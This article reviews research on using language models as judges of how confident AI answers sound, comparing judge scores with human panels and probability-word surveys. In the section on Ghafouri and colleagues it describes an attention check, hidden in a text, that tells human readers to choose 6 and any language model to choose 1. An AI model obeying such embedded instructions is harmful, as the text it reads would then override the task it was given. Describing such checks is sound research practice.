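# Can language models stand in for human judgments of how confident an AI sounds?

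## What it means to measure how confident an AI sounds

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give answers that can sound more or less confident. One answer reads, "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." Five people rated how confident it sounds, from 0 to 100, and gave it 50, 55, 60, 45 and 65. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, includes this example and introduces a dataset of such answers.

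Epistemic markers are phrases that signal certainty or doubt. "If I recall correctly" and "might" both signal doubt, which makes them hedges. Readers use these signals to decide how far to rely on an answer, so researchers want to measure them. Because asking people is slow and expensive, much recent work instead uses a second language model, called a model judge, which is given a text and instructions and returns a numerical score. The people whose ratings serve as its reference are the human panel. Model judges are appealing because the experiments are large. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge score long chains of reasoning step by step, for some 750 to 1,000 questions per combination of model, dataset and prompt.

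Someone still has to check that the judge's score matches the one human readers would have given. The standard for passing that check depends on what the score is supposed to measure and how the researcher plans to use it.

### Four questions about one sentence

The average of the five scores, 55, measures perceived confidence, or how sure the text sounds. Researchers also call this decisiveness, assertiveness or linguistic confidence. It depends on both the words and the reader. Tao and colleagues told their raters to ignore factual correctness and judge by word choice and tone.

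How sure a model is, called its intrinsic confidence, is separate from how confident it sounds, and it can't be measured directly from one sentence. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the model the same question repeatedly. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) draw 20 further answers and count the share that do not contradict the original. If 12 of the 20 also give 26 October 2021 and the other eight give different dates, intrinsic confidence is 0.6. The result depends on what counts as a contradiction. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are compatible answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born, but a stricter test that required answers to mean the same thing would count them as different and make the model look less sure. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, or its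 internal activations.

How likely the answer is to be right is a third, separate question. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so predictions with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100. A model can be very sure and wrong, like the hypothetical one Yona and colleagues describe, which learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. If such a model hedged a false claim because the claim was probably false, its words would understate its own confidence.

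Measurements on a real model show the same separation. Gani and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with openly available weights, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The steps of its reasoning sounded moderately sure, at 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three estimates of its intrinsic confidence for the same reasoning differed widely, at 0.607, 0.700 and 0.820. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly.

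Honesty concerns what a speaker believes and wants others to believe, and a hedge is weak evidence of either. People hedge out of politeness, as Ulmer and colleagues explain in their review of the linguistics. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that you did. People also hedge more with a manager or a teacher, and they hedge to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. They strengthen claims to persuade.

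The sentence about October 2021 illustrates how little one of these answers implies about the others. To produce it, Tao and colleagues gave a language model a question and its correct answer, and asked for phrasings at five levels of confidence. The model hedged because it was instructed to, so it makes little sense to ask whether the hedge was honest. That doesn't make 55 a worse measurement of how confident the sentence sounds.

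### The decisiveness prompt

Most judges of perceived confidence descend from a prompt by Yona and colleagues. They define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, going by the answer alone. In symbols, for an assertion A in a response R to a question Q:

dec(A; R, Q) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

The judge receives the question and the answer. It extracts each assertion and scores it between 0 and 1, with instructions to pay special attention to hedges. The judge also gets a few worked examples, all about an episode of the television series *Criminal Minds*. An answer that begins with "I think" gets 0.8. One that names two possible episodes gets 0.5 for each. One that says "I'm not really sure about this", followed by "I think" and "may be", gets 0.6. If the answer avoids the question, the judge should return an empty assertion and a score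 of 1.0.

Several of these choices affect what the number means. The prompt asks how likely a claim is to be true, so a judge that knows the facts must set them aside, which is hardest when a false claim is worded firmly. Gani and colleagues use a later version that asks how assertive the text is, and Tao and colleagues also tried a one-line prompt about the confidence in its tone. These questions are similar to the original, but a reader could well answer them differently.

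The examples also set the scale, for people as well as models. Tao and colleagues showed their raters a sample sentence with "I believe", scored 60, and one with "It might have been", scored 30. A judge that follows the *Criminal Minds* examples and a rater who follows these will differ by about 20 points on "I think" and "I believe", which mean nearly the same thing, without either making a mistake.

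Refusals cause the widest gap, because Yona and colleagues assign them 1.0 while Tao and colleagues instructed raters to give them 0. The 1.0 score does not affect Yona and colleagues' results, which exclude refusals. But a researcher who compares a judge that gives refusals 1.0 with raters who give them 0 will record the largest possible error on each refusal unless the refusals are removed first.

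So a test of a language model as a judge always evaluates a particular model with a particular prompt. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with survey ratings of hedging phrases. The original set-up reached a correlation of only 0.210, while the paper's own combination of model and prompt reached 0.665.

### Three roles for the model

The definition of decisiveness refers to a reader without specifying which one. Researchers fill the gap in three ways.

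A model can be used to estimate how confident a sentence sounds to the average reader. For the October 2021 sentence, it should return a score near 55. Nearly all the judges in the faithfulness literature are used this way. Tao and colleagues also treat the average rating as the truth, but they concede that this is not ideal, because they consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

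A model can also act as a member of a varied panel. Here the researcher wants the whole range of reactions, so the simulated readers should disagree about as much as real ones do. A model that returns 55 five times matches the average but not the spread, a common problem when language models stand in for survey respondents. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence of a statement as a distribution over the probabilities that different readers might perceive.

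As a simulated user, the model plays a person who reads the answer and then writes the date down, looks it up elsewhere, or drops the matter. Suppose readers accept any answer that sounds at least 60 out of 100 sure. A researcher who has only the average of 55 will predict that nobody accepts the date, when two of the five readers would. The threshold of 60 is also made up. Real readers consider the consequences of a mistake, and the stakes affect even how they interpret the words. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher likelihood when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A good score for how a text sounds is therefore not enough to predict what people will do with it.

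### The faithfulness score

Judges of perceived confidence matter because other results depend on them, above all those on faithful calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is. Yona and colleagues measure it with a faithfulness score. For an answer with N assertions,

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

where conf is the model's intrinsic confidence in the assertion. F equals 1 when the wording matches the intrinsic confidence everywhere. It falls when the model hides its doubts, and it falls just as much when the model hedges something it is sure of.

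Suppose an answer makes a single assertion with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, and a judge scores its decisiveness at 0.9. The gap is 0.3, so F = 0.70. If human readers had scored the same answer at 0.75, the gap would be 0.15 and F would be 0.85, so half of the apparent unfaithfulness would come from the judge.

A gap this large is plausible. Tao and colleagues include an example that states, without hedging, that Luce and Graham first met in South Carolina. Its five raters gave it an average of 78. In their prompt, Gani and colleagues score the equally unhedged "The answer is 100" at 1.0. One sentence proves little about readers in general, but if plain statements do sound less than fully certain to people, judges of this kind will exaggerate the overconfidence of every model that answers plainly.

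For a single assertion, the error in F can never exceed the error in the judge's score. Over many answers, the judge's upward and downward errors cancel if wording and intrinsic confidence are far apart, but not if they are close together, because the formula takes absolute values. Random error in the judge therefore makes a faithful model look less faithful than it is. For example, suppose a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence perfectly according to human readers, and the judge is right on average but off by 0.1 each time in one direction or the other. Every answer then scores 0.9 instead of 1.

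One could compare whole models by averaging F over all answers, which Yona and colleagues call the mean faithful generation metric (MFG). They point out that a model that always sounds certain, and whose intrinsic confidence averages 0.9, would score 0.9 without conveying anything about its doubts. Their conditional version, cMFG, sorts the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, averages F within each bin, and then averages the ten results, so that doubtful answers count as much as confident ones. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on cMFG. The five models in the study scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and the best score with an instruction to hedge was 0.70.

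Wording that ignores a model's confidence can score above 0.5, the baseline Yona and colleagues use for such wording. If intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average distance from 0.5 is 0.25, so a model that sounds exactly half-sure about everything scores 0.75, above every result in the study. For the same reason, a judge that squeezes its scores toward the middle of the scale can raise a model's cMFG with no change in the model.

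Gani and colleagues found that the score can also be too low when a model's intrinsic confidence stays in a narrow range, as it often does for reasoning models. If the range is 0.6 to 1.0, for example, six of the ten bins are empty, and if the software enters a zero for each of them, a perfectly faithful model scores 0.4. Their revised measure, cMFG\*, puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers, and ignores the parts of the scale the model never uses.

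This fixes the averaging, but the judge still scores decisiveness. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with a version trained further on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the further-trained version's reasoning was less decisive (0.463, down from 0.804), while one estimate of its intrinsic confidence was slightly higher (0.888, up from 0.841). The corresponding cMFG\* dropped from 0.821 to 0.529. They conclude that the training makes a model sound more cautious without making it less confident. This is plausible, since the reasoning contains more hesitation and self-correction, but it depends on the judge rating that hesitation as people would. In their validation, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.884 for short hedged answers but only 0.629 for longer texts.

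If a model always used "perhaps" at the same high level of confidence, a listener who knew this habit could decode the word without relying on how human readers interpret it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this idea on 13 models. For each marker, it computed the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where the marker appears, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. Within one task, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across tasks, they were off by 0.12 to 0.29, and the averages for different markers were close together. The models therefore have no stable meanings of their own for these markers. Even if they did, ordinary users would not know them, so the human reading remains the reference for anyone who cares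 about the effect on users.

A model can also express its confidence faithfully when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. Liu and colleagues correlated cMFG with calibration error, the average gap between a model's intrinsic confidence and its rate of correct answers. The correlations for 16 models ranged from −0.31 to 0.58. A positive correlation means that a model's words tended to match its confidence better on tasks where its calibration error was higher.

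### How to tell whether a judge agrees with people

Studies of model judges mostly report two figures, correlation and mean squared error. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the judge gives high scores to the same texts that people do. Pearson's correlation, the usual version, stays the same if all the judge's scores are shifted by a constant or stretched, while Spearman's uses only the ranking. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the judge's scores and the panel's, so a constant shift changes it. Tao and colleagues report an error of 278 for GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The square root gives a typical miss of about 17 points. The size of the error depends on the scale, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the same error would be 0.028.

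Tao and colleagues print six example sentences, which are enough to show how the measures behave. The last column shows scores for an invented judge that always scores ten points above the human average.

| Sentence (opening words) | Range of five ratings | Average | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day…" | 25–45 | 35 | 45 |
| "If I recall correctly…" | 45–65 | 55 | 65 |
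| "I would say Zerxus is…" | 55–70 | 62.4 | 72.4 |
| "The general consensus is…" | 60–80 | 70 | 80 |
| "The first meeting between…" | 70–85 | 77.6 | 87.6 |
| "I'm positive that…" | 85–95 | 90 | 100 |

The invented judge has a perfect correlation of 1 with the human averages and a mean squared error of 100. A second judge, which answers 66 every time, cannot tell any sentence from another. Yet on the four middle sentences alone, its mean squared error is about 71, lower than the first judge's. Correlation is the relevant measure for ranking models by how confident they sound, but a constant shift matters a great deal for the faithfulness score, which subtracts one number from another.

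Both figures should be compared with how well people agree with each other. Real differences between the six sentences contribute a variance of about 354, and differences between readers of the same sentence contribute about 44. The expected correlation between two readers is the sentences' share of the total variance, 354 / (354 + 44), or 0.89. For the four middle sentences it is only 0.65, because those sentences are more alike, not because readers disagree more about them. This effect is called range restriction.

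Disagreement among readers limits what any judge can achieve. The limit is the noise ceiling: the highest agreement a judge can reach with a human panel, given how much the panel disagrees with itself. If two readers correlate at r, and their deviations from the common view are independent, a judge that knew the common view exactly would correlate at √r with a single reader. With the average of k readers it would reach

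√( k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) )

For all six sentences, the ceiling is 0.94 against one reader and 0.99 against the average of five. For the middle four, it is 0.80 and 0.95. Six sentences are far too few to estimate a real ceiling, but the same calculation works for panels of any size. A judge that correlates at 0.75 with a single reader is close to the ceiling for the middle four sentences but well below it for all six.

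## Comparisons with surveys of probability words

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and intelligence analysts asked people to put numbers on words such as "likely" and "improbable". Researchers can use these surveys to check a model judge without recruiting raters. They have the judge score sentences that contain "likely", then compare its scores with the number people gave for the word. Several judges have done well on this check, but how strongly this supports their scores for individual answers depends on how researchers do the comparison.

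### What people mean by "likely"

In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a fixed scale for intelligence reports, on which "probable" stood for about 75% and "almost certain" for about 93%. Researchers later gave 23 NATO officers sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", changing only the probability words. The officers knew Kent's scale, but the probabilities they gave did not follow it.

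Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), who recounts this history in *Perception of Probability Words*, surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about the NATO phrases through social media. The median answer for "likely" was 70%, with the middle half of answers between 65% and 75%. For "unlikely" the median was 20%, and the middle half was twice as wide, from 10% to 30%. About 86% of all answers ended in 0 or 5, so a gap of one or two percentage points between a judge and a survey median means little. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, also found rounding in an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, one in five of whom rounded every estimate.

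In 1985 the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten studied 32 students and found that each interpreted probability phrases consistently. People seem to have stable interpretations that differ from one another's, so the spread in a survey reflects real differences between readers and not just carelessness.

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. They averaged the probabilities people assigned to 35 phrases that at least four studies had covered. The averages rise evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", but for 29 of the 35 phrases the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Some studies had asked about medicine, others about gambling or banking, and many gave no context. Vogel and colleagues also cite a comparison of British,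 Greek and Malaysian samples in which the order of 23 phrases stayed about the same while the numbers differed considerably. The order of the phrases is therefore a fairly solid human reference, but the numbers depend on who answers and what the sentence is about.

### The first comparisons with language models

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, compared ten models with 94 people in the United States. Every sentence described a named speaker's belief using the words "believes it is" and an uncertainty phrase such as "likely" or "doubtful". The researchers combined 14 phrases with 60 statements that nobody could verify, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets, to keep readers' own knowledge from affecting their answers. The study also used true and false statements, which shifted the models' numbers far more than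 people's. Each person read 28 of the sentences with unverifiable statements, two for each phrase, and chose how probable the speaker thought the statement was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, which gave 188 human answers per phrase.

To score the models, Belem and colleagues introduced proportional agreement. If P(k | u) is the share of human answers to phrase u that equal k, then a model that answers k earns

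PA = P(k | u)

which is the chance that a randomly chosen human answer to the same phrase is identical. Suppose half the panel answers 70 for "likely", 30% answers 75 and 20% answers 80. A model that answers 70 then earns 50 points out of 100, and one that answers 75 earns 30. The final score is the average over all 14 phrases.

The highest possible score was 27.6, which would have come from always giving the most common human answer. Google's Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4, while individual humans averaged 17.6. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than individuals. Two small models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), did much worse, scoring 11.1 and 8.1.

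Models can beat people at agreeing with people because the formula favors the most common answer. In the example, a person drawn at random from the panel has a 50% chance of earning 50 points, a 30% chance of earning 30 and a 20% chance of earning 20, which averages 38. In general, the expected score of a random panel member is Σ P(k | u)², which can never exceed the score for the most common answer. A model that reproduced the panel's variety perfectly would therefore have scored about 17.6, less than GPT-4. The high scores are good evidence that a model can stand in for the average reader, but not that it can stand in for a varied panel. The models' answers were more tightly bunched than people's, partly because the researchers took each model's single most probable answer. When they sampled answers at random instead, most models varied more, but GPT-4 did not.

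Proportional agreement also treats a near miss the same as a large error. GPT-4o scored only 18.9, but its mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of just 5.6 points across the 14 phrases, compared with 4.6 for GPT-4 and 8.9 for individual people. This difference is more useful than proportional agreement for the faithfulness score.

### Changes of prompt, language and model

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) reached a less favourable result in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (later published in *npj Complexity*). They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the people on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human one, although the medians matched exactly for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Part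 of the contrast with the earlier study comes from the statistics, because even a small difference can be significant if it is consistent enough. GPT-3.5, for example, differed significantly on "probable" with medians only five points apart.

Tang and colleagues also tried prompts whose sentences had "he" or "she" as the subject. The models' answers then bunched together even more, and for several phrases every answer was the same number. Switching between "he" and "she" made almost no difference, so the narrowing seems to come from the change of prompt rather than the subject's gender.

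Switching from English to Chinese changed the median for most phrases only a little, with some large exceptions. The median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. Translation may well be the cause, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which would make a statement sound likely rather than unlikely. ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, was also 40 points away from the human median on this phrase, but the humans had answered in English. Belem and colleagues object that such gaps could come from cultural differences between readers rather than a fault in the model. A researcher who wants to validate a model as a judge of Chinese answers needs Chinese-speaking readers for the comparison.

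Newer models still show a bias. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on 11 expressions. They compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had compiled from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do, but they placed most of the others too high. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models were about five points too high on average for these two words. A model with this bias would judge hedged answers to be slightly more confident than readers find them.

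The largest gap was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 and people at 37. In the older studies, some people took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so the average of 37 describes neither group. A model that answers 51 is 14 points from that average but close to what many readers think the word means.

Small models made more basic errors. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Llama3-8B, missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation made most models' repeated answers more consistent but didn't remove the upward bias, and it confused some small models further. GPT-5.4-nano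 sometimes read the scale backwards. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b once scored "almost certain" at 1 out of 100 because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Researchers who choose a small model as a judge to save money can't assume it will perform as well as a large one.

### Averages per phrase and scores for single answers

These models all answered direct questions about a phrase. Liu and Cohan instead tested a judge on the task it performs in their experiments. They took 16 of Fagen-Ulmschneider's phrases and sampled 110 sentences containing each one, ten from each of 11 datasets, for a total of 1,760. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, scored every sentence for decisiveness with the prompt from *MetaFaith*. Liu and Cohan averaged the scores for each phrase and compared them with the survey results. The table shows half of the phrases.

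| Phrase | Judge's average | Survey median | Middle half of survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Probably not | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 |
| About even | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| Likely | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Very good chance | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Almost certain | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |

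Across all 16 phrases, the judge's averages correlate with the survey medians at more than 0.99. The largest gap between them is 0.08, for "probably not". No other gap exceeds 0.05, and most people in the survey rounded their answers to the nearest 0.05.

In *MetaFaith*, the same judge with the same prompt had reached a correlation of only 0.665. Liu and colleagues rewrote 300 model answers to trivia questions to include a hedge from the survey in each, then correlated the judge's score for each individual answer with the survey average for its hedge.

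Averaging accounts for much of the difference. Imagine a judge that scores half of all sentences with "likely" at 0.5 and the other half at 0.9. Its average is 0.70, exactly the survey median, although it is off by 0.2 on every sentence. More generally, if a judge's errors are independent and cancel out within each phrase, averaging n sentences per phrase raises a correlation of r to

1 / √( 1 + (1/r² − 1)/n )

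With r = 0.665 and n = 110, the formula gives 0.99, about what Liu and Cohan found. For the older set-up from Yona and colleagues, whose correlation in the same test was just 0.210, it gives 0.91. That set-up's rank correlation on single answers was 0.063, so a set-up can score high on such a check while putting single answers in an almost random order.

Random error is probably not the whole explanation. For the 1,760 individual sentences to have a correlation of only 0.665 with the survey, scores for the same phrase would need a typical standard deviation of about 0.34. Given the averages, the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.39, which would require the judge to give nearly every sentence an extreme score. Range restriction could explain some of the remaining gap if many of the 300 rewritten answers contained hedges of similar strength.

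The human scores in the *MetaFaith* test are imperfect too, because nobody rated the 300 answers themselves. If readers interpret "likely" a little differently in an answer about a film director than in a list of phrases, a judge that interprets it as they do will score lower, so 0.665 may understate its agreement with real readers. But Liu and colleagues chose this judge from seven models and several prompts partly by its performance on these same answers, which tends to inflate its score.

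Which of the two figures to rely on depends on the use. Averages per phrase are good enough to compare how confident two models sound over thousands of answers, provided that the errors cancel for both models, but not to compute the faithfulness score, where errors on single answers don't cancel if a model's wording is close to its intrinsic confidence.

### Judges accepted for getting the order right

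In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) evaluated 80 models, using Llama 4 Maverick to judge how confident their wording sounded. To check the judge, they had it assign probabilities to sentences that combined 13 phrases with 20 unverifiable statements, in the same frame that Belem and colleagues had used. They concluded that the judge was reliable because it gave stronger phrases higher numbers, but they did not compare those numbers with any from people. The check also used a different prompt from the evaluation, whose prompt included the *Criminal Minds* examples and gave refusals a score of 0.

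A judge that scored every phrase 0.15 too high would pass this check. That bias would not affect one of the study's two main measures, the chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, because that measure depends only on the order of the scores. It would directly affect the other measure, calibration error. The study reports that confidence read from a model's wording beats two other kinds of confidence estimate on both measures. The check on the judge supports this finding better for the first measure than for calibration error.

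A test by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, has a similar weakness. They labelled 100 answers by hand, using a table of phrases and probabilities based on Vogel and colleagues, and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between their labels and GPT-5's scores. However, the answers came from a model they had trained to hedge according to the same table, with phrases such as "it is very likely that". The result shows that GPT-5 can recognise and order a few standard phrases, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-5 judges hedges in ordinary prose. Again, a rank correlation would not detect a constant bias.

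### What lists of phrases leave out

Fagen-Ulmschneider's list has "we believe" but not "I think", "might" or "if I recall correctly". More importantly, none of these lists includes an unhedged statement, so a judge can match the survey results for every phrase and still misjudge the unhedged answers that chatbots often give.

The fixed sentence frames make the task easier than real reading. In a frame such as "Maria believes it is likely that", the reader can easily see which word matters, whereas a real answer may contain two hedges, a reason and a confident closing sentence. Small changes in grammar can also affect how people interpret a phrase. Belem and colleagues cite research in which people took "I am almost certain" to be mainly about the speaker's knowledge, and "I believe it is almost certain" to be mainly about chance in the world.

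Phrases below 50% raise a separate problem, because someone who says there is "almost no chance" that a film won an award gives the claim a low probability but sounds very sure. The surveys record the probability, so they suit a judge built on Yona and colleagues' definition of decisiveness, which is also a probability, but not a judge instructed to rate how assertive a text sounds. Eight of the 16 phrases in Liu and Cohan's check are below 50%. Their judge's good result does not depend on these phrases, since its averages for the seven phrases above 50% still correlate with the survey at 0.98.

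Finally, the models' training text probably includes Kent's scale and Fagen-Ulmschneider's medians and raw data, which are all online, though none of these studies tests this. Petridis and colleagues suggest that models learn the order of the phrases from general usage, but they did not test that either. A model that learned from general usage should handle hedges outside the lists, such as "if I recall correctly", about as well as "likely", while one that memorised a table might not. Memorisation can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed from the survey on most of its phrases. A direct test would use phrases that no published survey covers, with human answers collected after the model's training data ends.

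## Comparisons with human ratings of whole answers

Two groups of researchers have collected large numbers of human ratings of whole texts, one mainly for arguments and comments and the other for single-sentence answers. Later studies have mostly reused these two datasets to check their language-model judges, so the way each group collected its ratings affects their results too.

### Long texts rated by coders and by the public

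Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues assembled 800 texts for *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), drawing equally on five sources: a dataset of persuasive arguments from the AI company Anthropic, reader comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, posts from the Reddit forum Change My View, sentences about scientific findings, and arguments in which Meta's Llama 3-8B assessed political claims. Fourteen coders rated the texts' assertiveness from 0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 10 (no room for doubt). On average, a coder's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the mean rating, but individual correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

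The best scorer in the first round of experiments was a version of GPT-4o that Ghafouri and colleagues had trained further on the coders' ratings. They then tested it on new texts and new readers. GPT-4 had explained whether political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true or false. GPT-4o was told to rewrite each explanation twice, once as assertively as possible, like a confident chief executive addressing the company, and once as unassertively as possible, like someone discussing an unfamiliar topic.

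A cross-section of 467 Americans each rated four explanations, for a total of 1,868 ratings. The researchers dropped anyone who failed their attention checks. One check, hidden inside an explanation, was an instruction for human readers to choose 6 and for any language model to choose 1.

| Explanations | Spearman's correlation | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.593 | 0.554 |
| Low (rewritten to sound unassertive) | 0.048 | 0.041 |
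| Medium (original wording) | 0.400 | 0.395 |
| High (rewritten to sound assertive) | 0.372 | 0.353 |

Ghafouri and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.55 in their discussion, but the table they refer to has 0.593. The first number matches Pearson's correlation and the second is Spearman's, so they don't conflict.

An overall correlation of 0.593 is respectable for a scorer trained on the judgments of 14 coders and tested against the reactions of several hundred other people. But a third of the explanations had been deliberately rewritten toward each end of the scale, so a scorer that could only distinguish the versions would already do fairly well overall. The correlations within the three bands are much lower.

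### How range restriction lowers a correlation

Range restriction causes part of that drop, and it would lower the figures for any judge. Suppose people rate nine answers from 1 to 9, and a judge scores them as follows.

| | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Judge's scores | 2, 1, 3 | 5, 4, 6 | 8, 7, 9 |
| Correlation within the band | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

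The judge's ratings are never off by more than one point, and its errors are the same in every band. Over all nine answers, its ratings correlate with people's at 0.95. Within a band, the correlation falls to 0.5, because the answers are only a point or two apart and an error of one point is enough to put two of them in the wrong order.

A standard formula estimates how large the fall should be for a judge that is equally accurate everywhere. If r is the correlation over all texts, and u is the spread of the human ratings within a band divided by their spread overall, the correlation within the band should be about

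r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Given the overall Pearson correlation of 0.554, the medium and high results fit this formula if the spread of ratings in those bands is about 60% of the overall spread. That is plausible, so these two results are not evidence that the scorer works worse within a band.

In the low band, however, the correlation is only 0.041. A narrow spread of ratings could explain this only if it were 6% of the overall spread, which would mean that readers found all the unassertive explanations practically the same. The published p-values imply about 82 explanations per band, which gives the correlation a margin of error of roughly ±0.22. But if ratings in the low band varied as much as in the other two, the expected correlation would be about 0.37, and a result near zero would be very unlikely by chance. So either readers found these explanations unusually alike, or the scorer barely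 distinguishes between heavily hedged texts.

For many purposes, the relevant figures are those within the bands. A researcher comparing two chatbots that both answer in plain, confident prose, for example, has texts from only one part of the scale. At a correlation of 0.4, a judge's scores account for about 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

One of the study's own results also differed depending on whether the scorer or people rated the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's wording reflected its certainty, which they estimated by asking it for an uncertainty score and adjusting that score to match its accuracy. The correlation with this estimate was 0.054 for the scorer's ratings, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.145 for the readers' ratings, which is weak but significant. The difference between the two could be chance, and either correlation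 supports the conclusion that the wording is a poor guide to certainty. Still, random errors in a judge's ratings push such correlations toward zero, which tends to make a model's language look even less informative than it is.

### Confident about what?

Longer texts can also express doubt in assertive language, a problem that rarely arises with single phrases. In one explanation, GPT-4 discusses a claim that insured people in Florida pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured. It lists several reasons why the number is hard to check and concludes that the claim oversimplifies. The trained scorer rated this text at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is defensible as a measure of how assertively the text presents its arguments, which the human raters had to judge. But it would be a poor answer to the decisiveness prompt, where the question is how likely the claim is to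 be true.

To check how often this ambiguity arises, Ghafouri and colleagues used GPT-4 to label explanations as calling a statement true, calling it false, or doing neither. Its labels matched human labels 86.7% of the time on a sample of 100. Even after they allowed for explanations that reached no verdict, the wording was still too assertive for the model's certainty.

Another of the paper's examples looks like an error. An explanation that says Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" negotiating down the national debt, and ends just as firmly, received a score of 0.0. The paper lists a temperature of 1.5 for these experiments. A high temperature makes a model's output more random, which may have contributed to both this score and the low correlations within the bands. Averaging several scores per text or lowering the temperature would be an easy improvement.

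### Short answers and the filter on disagreement

The second dataset consists of short answers rated for confidence instead of assertiveness. Tao and colleagues took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. They had four models (GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) phrase the correct answer to each question at five levels of confidence, ten times per level, which produced 40,000 sentences. They sampled 10,000 of these and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate them. Five workers rated each sentence, which gave 50,000 ratings.

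Every batch of 105 sentences included five that experts had already rated, and the researchers rejected workers whose ratings of these five differed too much from the experts'. Some of the remaining workers still gave refusals to answer a rating of 100, when the instructions called for 0. Tao and colleagues therefore identified the workers who had rated refusals correctly and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each of the five levels. They then discarded any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for the sentence's level. This left only 12,762 ratings, and the final benchmark contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three.

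The filter removed far more than occasional slips. It kept 26% of the ratings and 16% of the sentences. If all the workers had rated like the reliable ones, and their ratings had followed a bell curve, it would have kept about 68% of the ratings and 81% of the sentences. Many of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but the filter can also discard ratings from a careful worker who reads "I believe" as a sign of serious doubt.

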